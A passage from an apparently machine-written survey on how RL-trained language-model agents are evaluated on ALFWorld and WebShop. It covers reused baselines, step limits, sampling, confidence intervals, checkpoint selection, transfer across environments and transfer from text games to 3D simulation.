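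| 2026 | DARS, 7 billion parameters | 98.6% | 88.5% |

These scores come from different tests. For example, the 2020 agent played in seen rooms, while ReAct played in unseen ones. ReAct's 71% is also its score with the best of six sets of worked examples, and its average over the six was 57%.

The last three agents all started from Qwen2.5-7B, so the gains since 2025 don't come from a newer language model. Most of them come from longer training rather than a better algorithm. When Chen and colleagues trained GiGPO for longer, it reached 98.1% on ALFWorld and, after 600 rounds, 84.3% on WebShop. The longer training accounts for 7.3 of the 7.8 points by which DARS beats the published GiGPO score on ALFWorld, and for 9.1 of the 13.3 points on WebShop.

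### Old baselines in new tables

Researchers normally compare a new method with GRPO and GiGPO. Retraining them takes time and hardware, so some researchers reuse scores from earlier papers. The GACA paper does this and gives the source and WebShop step limit for each set of quoted results.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* that their baselines share the training and test set-up of their own method. But their ALFWorld scores for the untrained model, GRPO and GiGPO, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, match Feng and colleagues' 2025 scores to the decimal. New runs would be very unlikely to produce six exact matches, so these scores are probably repeated from the earlier paper.

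Copying a baseline score from another paper is risky because the same baseline can score differently from one paper to the next. For GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues report 77.6%. Chen and colleagues measured 69.8% after the same number of rounds, and Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPO*, measured 70.6% after 200 rounds. A new method that scored 78% would look barely better than GRPO against the first score, but 7 to 8 points better against the other two.

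There seem to be no comparable scores for the current frontier models. Feng and colleagues' 2025 table includes GPT-4o, at 48.0% on ALFWorld, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 60.3%, but both models are out of date. Lei and colleagues have since measured 75% for an untrained Qwen3 with only 8 billion parameters. Most later papers compare small open models with one another.

### Which tasks are in the test

*Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on all 500 WebShop test requests and all 274 ALFWorld test games, with separate ALFWorld scores for seen and unseen rooms. It uses a fixed sample of 128 tasks only to monitor training. Several other papers, including those on GACA and SHARPO, take their final score from a set of 128 tasks.

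With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA and DARS both score 96.9% on ALFWorld, but these scores aren't directly comparable because GACA's is for seen rooms and DARS's is for unseen ones. The two sets also have different mixes of chores, and a method can help more on one set than on the other. For example, with a small Qwen3 model, Zheng and colleagues' method beat its strongest competitor by 3.6 points in seen rooms and 6.0 in unseen rooms.

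### Store size, step limits and memory

In WebShop, researchers also choose how many of the full catalogue's 1.18 million products to load. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000, and *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) uses 100,000. The search engine returns at most 50 products, so a vague query is much more likely to find something suitable in a store of 1,000 than in a larger one.

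The size of the store also affects which requests are available. The 100,000 products Liao and Liang use come with 1,021 human-written requests. At that rate, 1,000 products would have about ten. Zhu and colleagues test on 256 episodes, so they presumably use either a specially chosen set of products or program-generated requests.

Step limits vary too. Zhu and colleagues allow 15 steps in WebShop and 30 in ALFWorld, where the original limit is 50. Liao and Liang first tried 15 steps in WebShop, but a Llama model ran out of steps in 80% of episodes, so they raised the limit to 25. Other researchers allow 30. The GACA paper quotes WebShop results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with HGPO, a variant of GiGPO that takes more account of what happened before each step. The model scored 77.2% with 15 steps and 79.3% with 30. The second result also comes from a newer version of the training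 software, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference.

The amount of history in the prompt can matter more than any of this. The GACA paper quotes results in which a small GiGPO agent improved from 66.5% to 73.2% on WebShop when it saw the last four steps instead of the last two. That gain is larger than those many papers report for new algorithms.

Such choices can change a model's score considerably. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B model completed 7.8% of WebShop tasks in Feng and colleagues' test, but 28 out of 100 in Liao and Liang's. Liao and Liang gave it 25 steps instead of 15, kept all its past actions in the prompt, and let it try again up to twice after an invalid action without using up a step.

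### Sampled or greedy answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Zhu and colleagues test with greedy decoding, the GACA paper samples at a temperature of 0.4 for its small ALFWorld agent, and Liao and Liang sample at 0.7.

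Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat, but it can get an agent stuck in a loop, as happened when the ALFWorld team's agent kept repeating failed commands. It can also misrepresent how well an agent performs when it normally samples. Liao and Liang replaced one action in each failed episode, looking for the replacement that most improved the agent's chance of success. Choosing the replacement by greedy replay left the agent's success rate on ALFWorld 8 to 13 percentage points lower than choosing it from several sampled runs.

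Zhu and colleagues average three greedy attempts at each ALFWorld game. Since the game is deterministic, the attempts should go almost the same way, so the second and third add little information.

### How much of a score is chance

Suppose an agent has a true success rate of $p$ and attempts $n$ randomly chosen tasks. The standard error of its measured success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

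For a success rate of 90% on 128 tasks, the standard error is 2.65 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

| Tasks in the test | Margin at 75% success | Margin at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | ±7.5 points | ±5.2 points |
| 256 | ±5.3 points | ±3.7 points |
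| 500 | ±3.8 points | ±2.6 points |

The difference between two agents' scores is affected by the error in both. If each agent attempts its own 128 tasks and succeeds about 90% of the time, the margin of error for the difference is about ±7 points. Many claimed gains are smaller than that. On ALFWorld, GACA beats the best quoted HGPO results by 2.0 points with the small model and 2.2 with the larger one. Zhao and colleagues beat their strongest baselines by 1.6 points with the small model. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 tasks per agent, but ALFWorld has only 274 test games.

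The simple formula becomes unreliable near 100%, where the Wilson interval works better. For an agent that completes 126 of 128 games, the Wilson interval is about 94.5% to 99.6%, which includes the ALFWorld scores of GACA, DARS and the retrained GiGPO. One game in 128 is 0.8 percentage points, so DARS's 0.5-point lead over the retrained GiGPO is less than one game.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

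During training, researchers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and test it. If they report the highest score, that score partly reflects luck. A run of 150 rounds with a test every five rounds has 30 checkpoints. If all 30 had a true success rate of 90% and each were tested independently on 128 tasks, the best score would be about 95% on average.

The real bias is usually smaller, because early checkpoints are too weak to get the highest score and all the checkpoints are normally tested on the same games. If only five equally good checkpoints could get the highest score, the expected bias would be about 3 points.

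The GACA paper reports enough detail to check how much selecting the best checkpoint affected the ALFWorld score of its 1.5-billion-parameter agent. The researchers tested the agent every five rounds over 300 rounds, three times at each point, and selected the checkpoint with the best average, which was round 275 at 96.9%. The final checkpoint scored 96.1%, so selection made little difference. But the checkpoint from round 150 scored 89.1%, 89.8% and 97.7% in its three tests, so it could have looked better than the round 275 checkpoint if each had been tested only once.

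Chen and colleagues retested checkpoints that had been selected for scoring best during training. In about half of the ALFWorld and WebShop runs for which they report scores for both the selected and final checkpoints, the final one did better. In one run with RLOO, another group-based training method, the selected checkpoint scored 75.8% in the new tests and the final one scored 86.9%.

Reporting only the final checkpoint, as Du and colleagues do after 200 rounds, removes the selection bias, but the model may score unusually low when training ends. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO run with the larger model, the selected checkpoint scored 87.4% on ALFWorld and the final one 81.1%. Another solution is to select the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report its score on a different set. Zheng and colleagues keep their monitoring and final tests separate.

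### Several training runs or several tests of one

Most papers print a ± figure after each score, but it doesn't always measure the same thing. GACA's 98.2% ± 0.4 on ALFWorld comes from testing one trained agent three times. Du and colleagues trained each agent three times from the start, and their GRPO result is 70.6% ± 7.8. Their ± figure is far larger mainly because training is unpredictable. The order of the tasks and the agent's early successes differ between runs, and the effects of these differences can build up.

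Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, state that their ± figures come from repeated tests of each checkpoint, not from separate training runs. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about their ALFWorld results. Their small DARS agent scored 96.9% ± 0.0 over four tests, which shows that it performs very consistently, but another training run might not produce an equally good one.

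Even three training runs can leave a comparison uncertain. In Du and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, SHARPO, which uses a successful attempt at the same task to judge the steps of failed ones, beat GRPO by 14.3 points. But the GRPO runs varied so much that, by Welch's t-test, there would be about a 9% chance of a gap at least that large if the two methods were equally good. The WebShop result is stronger evidence for SHARPO. The gap there was smaller, at 9.1 points, but both methods' results varied much less between runs, and the corresponding probability is below 0.1%.

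### What matched comparisons can show

A researcher could reply that this matters little if a paper tests all its methods the same way. An easy store or a generous step limit would then help every method, and the ranking could still be right even if the scores mean little outside the paper.

Testing two agents on the same games makes it easier to tell which is better. Games that both win or both lose don't help separate them, so only the games where their results differ count. Suppose one agent wins 118 of 128 games and the other wins 110. If they attempted different games, this gap of 6 points would be within the margin of error. But if they attempted the same games, their results might differ on only ten, with the first agent winning nine of those. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

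Some of the 2026 results meet this standard. Zheng and colleagues gave every method the same final test on all 500 WebShop requests. With a small Qwen3 model, their method succeeded on 75.2% of requests, compared with 56.4% for GRPO. That difference is more than three times the margin of error for two separate tests of that size. Du and colleagues used the same model, prompts, rewards and number of rounds for every method.

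Matching training time can also shrink a lead. On WebShop, the larger DARS agent is 13.3 points ahead of the published GiGPO score but only 1.5 points ahead of a GiGPO agent that trained for as long. On ALFWorld with the small model, DARS leads by about 10 points in both comparisons.

Even a ranking from matched tests holds only for the conditions of those tests. Shared settings may suit one method better than another. For example, PPO collapsed into invalid actions when Chen and colleagues trained it with the script they used for the other methods. The ranking can also depend on the measure. When they trained the larger model on WebShop from the start for 250 rounds, GiGPO had the higher success rate (77.3% against 76.2%), but DARS had the higher task score (87.9 against 85.7). The difference in success rate was small enough to be due to chance.

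### Whether the environments still separate strong agents

ALFWorld no longer separates well-trained agents with 7 billion parameters. GiGPO, GACA and DARS all reach about 98%, and Chen and colleagues attribute their small gain to scores having almost no room left to rise. Newer models may do well without being trained on it. In one failed episode that Liao and Liang use as an illustration, Qwen3.8-flash completed the chore from every point where they let it take over, whichever action came first.

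High scores also make ALFWorld less useful for training, because GRPO needs groups with mixed results. If an agent succeeds 98% of the time on every task, about 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain only successes. Zhu and colleagues found that 59–64% of groups in their early ALFWorld runs already had all successes or all failures.

Methods can still differ in their ALFWorld scores when training runs are shorter or models are smaller. DARS, for example, has its 10-point lead with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. ALFWorld also remains hard for models trained only on other tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and three puzzle games, and their best version completed 16.1% of the unseen ALFWorld games.

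Besides success, researchers could measure the share of an agent's steps that were unnecessary, which could distinguish two agents that both finish nearly every chore. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, identify such steps by replaying successful episodes with individual steps left out, though they use the results for training.

WebShop leaves more room for improvement than ALFWorld. The methods that Du and colleagues compared succeed in 61.7% to 75.3% of episodes, and untrained models of similar size do much worse. Liao and Liang's Llama agent, for example, succeeded in 14 of 100 episodes. But the best trained agents are getting close to the highest success rate the scoring allows. DARS reached 88.5%, slightly above the 85.4% that Yao and colleagues' program with access to the hidden attributes achieved on the original test requests. The higher score is possible because an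 agent can search more than once, which the program did not do, but the newer test may also have been easier.

WebShop's scoring errors also make the remaining failures hard to interpret. Some of the 11.5% of episodes that DARS fails may be acceptable purchases, like those Ma and colleagues found among their agent's failures. A further gain of a few points might therefore mean only that an agent had learned to match the listings' exact wording.

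## Which abilities the scores reflect and whether they carry over

To buy the right shirt in WebShop, an agent has to write a query, pick a product from the results, read its page and select a size. WebShop's score combines these skills, just as ALFWorld's success rate combines searching a room, remembering what was there and acting in the right order. Researchers have tried to separate the skills by doing part of the task for the agent, withholding information, and moving trained agents to environments they have never seen.

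### Searching or choosing

Yao and colleagues gave their program access to the hidden attributes to separate the effects of searching and choosing. The program takes another shopper's query and makes every choice after that. If it scores far better than the shopper did with the same query, the shopper lost points mainly when choosing.

| Query | Shopper's own success rate | Program's success rate | Program's task score |
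|---|---|---|---|
| the request, pasted in unchanged | 9.6% (buys the first result) | 85.4% | 94.9 |
| written by the imitation-trained agent | 29.1% | 84.2% | 94.5 |
| a human expert's first | | 85.6% | 94.5 |
| a human expert's last | 59.6% | 87.8% | 95.5 |

When a WebShop agent searches with the plain request, making perfect choices after the search raises the success rate from 9.6% to 85.4%. Yao and colleagues conclude that choosing the right actions was a major bottleneck for agents of the time, but that a better query still helps.

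The program has access to the scoring formula and the hidden attribute lists, so it never loses points for a synonym that the formula misses. It also takes hundreds or thousands of steps per request, while the experts visited about 11 pages. Some of the gap between the experts' 59.6% and the program's 87.8% therefore comes from advantages that no shopper has, rather than from better choices.

Perfect searching would also make the task look easy. Yao and colleagues point out that a program could search for the target product's name, which would almost always put that product first in the results and leave only the options to choose. So the experiment shows that ordinary queries usually find something suitable, though better queries could still help. If Yang's lower figures for a similar program are correct, searching accounts for much more of the difficulty.

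Queries also matter more to a real agent than to the program. The program did slightly worse with the imitation-trained agent's queries than with the plain request, but when Yao and colleagues made the agent use the plain request, its task score and success rate each fell by about 3 points. This is probably because the program checks all 50 results, while an agent opens only a few and so benefits from a query that ranks a suitable product higher.

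### Options and comparisons

In WebShop, options were the hardest part of choosing a product. Human experts did better than the agents on attributes, options, type and price. Their largest lead over the imitation-trained agent was 28 percentage points, on options, and further training with reinforcement learning widened that gap.

People find options hard as well. The table breaks down the 200 human purchases that Yao and colleagues scored both automatically and by hand. (The paper labels the last column "Result", but options are the only part of the formula left.)

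| Shoppers | Scoring | Price | Type | Attributes | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average workers | automatic | 95.0 | 92.9 | 71.7 | 50.5 |
| Average workers | by hand | 95.0 | 93.8 | 75.3 | 57.0 |
| Experts | automatic | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.1 | 56.1 |
| Experts | by hand | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 66.8 |

Giving credit for synonyms recovers almost half the points the experts lost on attributes, but only about a quarter of those they lost on options. Most of the option errors were therefore real mismatches, at least according to the people who rescored them.

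Good shoppers also compare products. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the request is for a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 by 20 inches, in a colour called "gingko light". The human shopper took 17 actions. They opened a product, read its description, looked at several others, then returned to the first and selected the size and an option named "nudes (gingko light)". This earned the full reward. An agent trained by imitation and RL searched once, opened a different product and bought it without selecting any options, for a reward of 0.25.

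An agent has to remember a product after leaving its page to shop as the person did. Yao and colleagues gave their imitation agent the previous page and its last five actions, but its task score fell from 59.9 to 57.3, apparently because the model couldn't use the extra text. Newer language models can use such text, as the small GiGPO agent did when its prompt covered more past steps.

The early agent also got stuck when it always chose its most probable button instead of sampling. Its task score dropped from 60.6 to 45.1, and Yao and colleagues mention agents going back and forth between two pages. Always using the most probable search query, by contrast, raised the score slightly, to 62.0.

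As models became better readers, a larger share of their failures may have come from searching for products rather than choosing among them. In the GPT-4 agent failures that Ma and colleagues examined, the agent more often failed to retrieve a suitable product than overlooked a detail.

### Observing and recovering in ALFWorld

In ALFWorld's 3D simulator, Shridhar and colleagues tested an agent that received no observations and had to act from memory. It never succeeded in seen or unseen rooms, while the full agent completed 18.8% of tasks in seen rooms and 10.1% in unseen ones. The agent without observations failed because objects change places from game to game, so memorising a sequence of commands doesn't work in the simulator or in the text games.

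Letting agents try other commands after a failure helped with nearly every type of chore. The table shows success rates in the text games with and without these retries. The first six rows are for separate agents, each trained on one type of chore, and the last is for a single agent trained on all of them.

| Chore | Seen, with retries | Seen, without | Unseen, with retries | Unseen, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
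| Pick & Place | 61% | 43% | 46% | 33% |
| Examine in Light | 39% | 31% | 22% | 17% |
| Clean & Place | 44% | 30% | 39% | 26% |
| Heat & Place | 81% | 69% | 74% | 70% |
| Cool & Place | 60% | 50% | 100% | 76% |
| Pick Two & Place | 29% | 38% | 24% | 12% |
| All, one agent | 40% | 19% | 37% | 22% |

When their results are weighted by the number of games of each type, the six specialists would together complete about 52% of the games in either set, well ahead of the single agent. They also depended less on retries. Without retries, the specialists would lose 10 to 12 points overall, while the single agent lost 21 in seen rooms and 15 in unseen ones.

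A specialist agent that handles only heating can follow the same steps every time: find the object, take it, heat it and carry it to its destination. The single agent has to recognise which of six sequences applies, and it seems to have made more mistakes that a second try could fix. But some of the specialists' advantage probably comes from each having a full training run for one type of chore.

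Shridhar and colleagues also varied what the agent could remember. Keeping the opening list of receptacles in view helped in unseen rooms, where the agent needed it to name the furniture correctly, but may have been unnecessary in seen rooms. A running memory of earlier steps helped most in seen rooms. Agents trained on only a few games memorised them, so they scored high in training but zero on the test games.

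### Skills that fit in a prompt

The main skills in ALFWorld are still finding the object, remembering which cabinets are empty and following the steps of the chore, but a prompt can now supply much of the method. The starting prompt in *HarnessX* has a table of the steps for each of the six chores. It also instructs the agent to search each place at most once before going back to any, open closed containers, keep count of the objects it still needs, and choose every command from the list of admissible actions.

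*HarnessX* then uses another language model to study the agent's failures and revise the prompts, tools and control software over up to 15 rounds. The agent's weights stay the same. The table gives the success rates before the revisions and the highest rates reached during them.

| Model | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, best | WebShop, before | WebShop, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
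| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 97.8% | 55.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.0% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 49.0% |

Counting a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds raises these scores. The tasks used for the final scores also guided the revisions, so some of the gain may not hold for new tasks. The results are still useful for comparing the two environments. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 31 points to 3 in ALFWorld but grew slightly in WebShop, from 24 to 27.

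Better instructions and software could therefore provide most of what the small model lacked in ALFWorld, at least for these 134 games, so a high score there may reflect good instructions as much as the model's own planning. Instructions and software could provide less of what it lacked in WebShop, where each request requires a new judgment about whether a listing fits. When *HarnessX* also trained the small model's weights on WebShop, the best success rate rose from 49% to 54%, still well below what the larger models achieved without training.

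### Moving agents between five environments

If training teaches general habits, such as searching systematically and checking before acting, an agent trained in one environment should improve in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model with GRPO in a single environment, then tested it in five without further training.

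Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, the environments were SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items; and BabyAI, a grid world with short instructions such as "go to the yellow ball". The table shows the results for WebShop and ALFWorld, averaged over eight attempts at each of 200 tasks.

| Trained on | WebShop, 3B | WebShop, 7B | ALFWorld, 3B | ALFWorld, 7B |
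|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 15.3 | 28.6 | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| WebShop | 87.9 | 86.5 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| ALFWorld | 21.9 | 34.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| SearchQA | 23.0 | 47.1 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 | 38.3 | 11.0 | 31.5 |
| BabyAI | 28.4 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 28.1 |

The WebShop figures may be task scores rather than success rates, because Xi and colleagues keep WebShop's partial credit and don't say which measure they report. The table also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

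Training on one environment raised a model's score there by an average of 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model. In the other environments, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points, less than a tenth as large.

Results varied widely around the average. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and new environment. They rose every time on BabyAI and TextCraft and in six cases out of eight on WebShop, but in only three on ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute ALFWorld's few gains to its strict rules about commands and its sparse feedback. The reply "Nothing happens" does not help an agent adapt to the new interface.

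Training carried over most clearly from SearchQA to WebShop. Training on SearchQA raised WebShop scores by 8 points for the 3B model and 18 for the 7B model. Xi and colleagues compare two attempts at the same shopping task. The untrained model pasted the whole request into the search box, got many irrelevant results and chose a product from the wrong category. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. An agent scores better in both environments if it writes a good query and finds the relevant part of a long result.

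In one example, ALFWorld training did not teach an agent to refine its searches when answering a SearchQA question. The agent kept sending nearly identical queries and giving the same answers until it failed. An agent trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific and recovered.

Xi and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the agents' failures into eight types. Contradicting themselves or forgetting what they had done accounted for 4.3% of failures on WebShop among agents trained there, compared with 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. Agents therefore seem to learn to keep track of products across long pages largely by training on WebShop itself.

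In every setting, more than 10% of failures were cases where the agent became confident it had found the answer or finished an important step, and stopped checking. RL may encourage this habit, since methods that discount later rewards favour an agent that buys at once over one that reads the description first.

### Whether lists of valid actions make agents dependent

Training on BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, the largest drop in the study. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. They argue that the agent couldn't form valid actions without it and had become worse at planning ahead.

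Shridhar and colleagues had seen something similar with their early agents. When trained with ALFWorld's list of admissible actions, the agents overfitted and then failed completely in the 3D environment. The agent trained to write its own commands sometimes succeeded there, so the difficulty of 3D can't be the whole explanation. But those early agents had little prior knowledge of language or kitchens. A modern language model given a list in its prompt still writes out its chosen command, which may leave it better prepared to work without the list.

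Xi and colleagues' other results fit the explanation poorly. The same BabyAI training almost doubled the 3B model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4. It also slightly improved the 7B model's scores in ALFWorld and TextCraft, neither of which provided a list at each step. If dependence on the list were the main cause, the training should have lowered those scores too.

Agents that trained in two environments in turn provide further evidence. A 7B agent that trained on WebShop and then on BabyAI still scored 86.4 on WebShop, practically the same as before. Working with a list throughout the second stage did not make it forget how to act without one. But when an agent trained on TextCraft and then on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. BabyAI training seems to damage shopping ability that an agent has gained indirectly, but not what it has learned by training on WebShop itself.

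BabyAI also differs from WebShop in the behaviour it rewards. Its tasks are short, and the best approach is usually to find the named object and go straight to it. After training on the easier BabyAI tasks, the 3B model needed an average of 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8. Acting on the first plausible object works poorly when shopping in WebShop or searching a kitchen in ALFWorld. This habit could explain some of the losses, including the 3B model's fall from 13.2 to 4.5 in ALFWorld, but not its improvement in WebShop.

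Xi and colleagues did not vary the list of admissible actions while keeping everything else the same, so their comparison can't separate its effect from that of the tasks. The list is probably at most part of the cause, so removing it from ALFWorld training would make the test harder but wouldn't necessarily produce an agent that does better elsewhere.

### Harder tasks and different wording

Training carries over very well within one environment. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7B model solved them, then trained the model on one half and tested it on both. The table gives its scores on the hard tasks.

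| Training | WebShop, hard tasks | ALFWorld, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.4 | 21.4 |
| easy tasks only | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| hard tasks only | 81.4 | 94.6 |

An agent trained only on easy tasks scored within five points of one trained on hard tasks, so much of what the model learned must be common to all the tasks in an environment. This could be good general strategy, but it could also be the command format or the way one search engine behaves. The "hard" tasks may have been hard for the untrained model partly because they left less room for errors with the interface.

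Changing the wording had a larger effect on Shridhar and colleagues' agent. When goals written by people replaced the template goals, its success rate in the 3D simulator fell from 19% to 8% in seen rooms and from 10% to 3% in unseen ones. The chores were the same, so the agent had partly learned to respond to particular phrases. It still completed 20% of the simplest chores in seen rooms, down from 30% with the template goals. Current language models have already learned that "chill" means "cool" before they are trained on these chores, so their success rates would probably fall less.

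Other changes would help separate strategy from familiarity with an interface. Renaming ALFWorld's commands would leave the chores and rooms unchanged, so any drop in score would come from the new wording. Moving a shopping agent to a new product category would keep the same buttons but make its knowledge of the old listings less useful.

### General habits or one interface

The gains on WebShop from training on SearchQA are good evidence that some habits are general. So is the 10-point gain on WebShop that the 7B model got from training on TextCraft, since crafting and shopping have little in common on the surface. But some of that 10-point gain may come from practice in replying in the required format and acting on feedback. Any multi-step training provides this practice, and an untrained model with a low score can improve a lot from it.

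If agents learned mainly general habits, training in one environment should help them in the other. The final scores show little sign of this. A 7B agent trained on WebShop and then on ALFWorld scored 90.7 on ALFWorld, compared with 92.0 for one trained only on ALFWorld. An agent trained in the opposite order scored 83.0 on WebShop, compared with 86.5 for one trained only on WebShop. The earlier training may still have saved some time.

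Gains in environments an agent was not trained on can also disappear. WebShop training raised the 7B model's BabyAI score from 67.0 to 79.2, and ALFWorld training raised it to 72.9. But training on ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the score to 49.7, well below that of the untrained model. If both environments had taught robust general habits, training on one after the other should not have made the agent worse.

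Most of the improvement in these experiments therefore seems specific to the training environment. A smaller part seems to carry over when two environments require the same activity, such as writing queries. The evidence comes mainly from two fairly small models in the same family, and larger models might transfer more.

One agent can, however, be trained for several environments. The agent trained on WebShop and then ALFWorld still scored 86.0 on WebShop, almost as high as before it learned the household commands. Xi and colleagues also trained agents on all five environments in succession, and these agents did about as well as one trained on a mixture of all five. They forgot more in ALFWorld and SearchQA, the two environments where training elsewhere had helped least.

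## From text commands to a physical household

Training in ALFWorld does little to improve an agent's scores in other text environments, but Shridhar and colleagues built it to test transfer from the text games to the matching 3D rooms. Their agent, BUTLER, learned its policy only in the text games, and two extra parts connected that policy to the 3D simulator.

### How BUTLER sees and moves

An image detector supplies BUTLER's observations. Shridhar and colleagues took a detector pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on 50,000 images from ALFRED's training rooms to outline and label 73 kinds of object. A template turns the labels into a sentence like those in the text game, such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1 and a tomato 1."

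The text policy receives this sentence, but not the image, and outputs a command. If the detector misses a mug on the countertop, the sentence omits the mug, and the agent searches somewhere else.

A controller then turns the command into movements. To pick something up, it gives the simulator the detector's outline of the object. To go somewhere, it follows a route planned from a ready-made map, without checking its progress. The map also gives the position and camera angle from which to use each piece of furniture. Shridhar and colleagues acknowledge that supplying this map is a strong assumption, since a robot in an unfamiliar home would have to make its own.

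### Where BUTLER lost points

The table shows success rates for a single agent trained on all six types of chore. Each row adds one difficulty to the row above.

| Test | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% | |
| 3D, with perfect perception and movement | 37% | 26% | physical constraints |
| 3D, with the detector and controller | 19% | 10% | perception and control |
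| 3D, with goals worded by people | 8% | 3% | language |

In the second row, the agent gets a list of the objects in view from the simulator and moves instantly from place to place. The remaining difference from the text game is physical. Size doesn't matter when the agent puts an object in a receptacle in the text game, but in 3D a large pot may not fit in the microwave. Shridhar and colleagues also blame detector errors and collisions for this loss, but neither can affect an agent with perfect perception and movement.

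Problems with perception and control lowered this agent's success rate the most, by 18 points in seen rooms and 16 in unseen ones. Physical constraints lowered it by only 3 and 9 points, but they had a much larger effect on the agents that each trained on one type of chore. Weighted by the number of games, those agents' success rate falls from 69% in text to 43% with perfect perception in seen rooms, and from 68% to 35% in unseen rooms.

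Some of that drop is probably due to selection. Shridhar and colleagues trained eight agents for each type of chore and used the one with the best text score on each test set, so the text scores include some luck. Specialists chosen by training score reached roughly 52% in text. Compared with that figure, the drop was still 9 points in seen rooms and 17 in unseen ones.

Some of the loss from human wording may also come from errors in the instructions themselves. Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026), in *RoboAgent*, found that many of ALFRED's human-written instructions don't match the task. They kept about 15,000 of 20,000 training instructions after removing those that seemed to describe the wrong object. If the test instructions have similar errors, BUTLER would have failed some tasks however well it understood English.

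Converting images to text seems to have helped BUTLER despite the detector's mistakes. Shridhar and colleagues also trained two agents that received numerical image features instead of sentences. These agents completed 10–11% of tasks in seen rooms and 5–6% in unseen ones, roughly half BUTLER's success rates.

### Whether to train in text or in 3D

Because the text game leaves out physical constraints, training in 3D from the start might work better. Shridhar and colleagues compared three agents, each trained for 50,000 episodes: one only in text, one only in 3D, and one with 75% of its training in text and the rest in 3D. All three had perfect perception and movement when tested in 3D.

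| Training | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms | Training episodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| 3D only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
| Mixed | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

The agent trained only in text did better than the one trained in 3D in unseen rooms, but worse in seen ones. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that the text game lets an agent focus on the chore, because neither the agent nor the expert it copies fails for physical reasons. The 3D agent quickly overfitted to the rooms it trained in. Adding some 3D practice to text training didn't combine the advantages of both.

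The difference in unseen rooms is about 15 of 134 games, only just outside the margin of error for two separate tests of that size. The difference in seen rooms is about 9 of 140 games and could easily be chance. Each score is also the best the agent reached on that test set.

Perfect perception favours text training in this comparison because it removes perception errors, which only 3D training could teach an agent to handle. An agent that has practised with a faulty detector might learn to check again, for example. But the comparison also puts text training at a disadvantage, because it could have completed about seven times as many episodes in the same time.

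### Text and images with newer models

These results come from a small network trained in 2020. Current vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can read a picture of a kitchen without a separate detector. They still do much better when they get ALFWorld's description of the room in words.

| Agent | Images | Text, seen rooms | Text, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 24.0% | 78.6% | 83.6% |
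| RoboAgent, 3 billion parameters | 77.6% | 92.1% | 94.0% |

RoboAgent, the agent that Xu and colleagues trained, splits planning into smaller questions, such as where a mug is likely to be and whether one is in view, and a single model answers them all. During training, the simulator's records supplied the right answers. The researchers then tested the same model in the text game without further training, and it scored about 15 points higher than it had with images.

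The GPT-4o scores come from earlier papers, and the size of the model's gap is uncertain because Feng and colleagues reported only 48.0% for GPT-4o in text, which would make the gap 24 points instead of more than 50.

Poor visual recognition is only part of the explanation, because the text also contains more information than the images. According to *VIPER* (2025), which describes an agent that chooses actions from written descriptions of images, the text gives object identifiers and mentions objects that the image doesn't show. The label "mug 2", for example, identifies the object as a mug and gives the agent the name to use in a command. But the text is less informative when the only response is "Nothing happens". *TALES* (2025), a collection of text games that includes ALFWorld, notes that images made up for this in the original design.

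Having to search for objects also affects success. EB-ALFRED is a set of household tasks from *EmbodiedBench* (2025), which tests multimodal models as agents. It uses the same simulator as ALFWorld, but the agent can go directly to any object, whereas an ALFWorld agent can only go to furniture and look for the object there. With images, GPT-4o completes 56.3% of tasks on EB-ALFRED and 24.0% on ALFWorld, even though EB-ALFRED's instructions are more complicated. The prompts and step limits differ, but a model that mainly had trouble interpreting images would be unlikely to improve so much.

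### Asking the right question about an image

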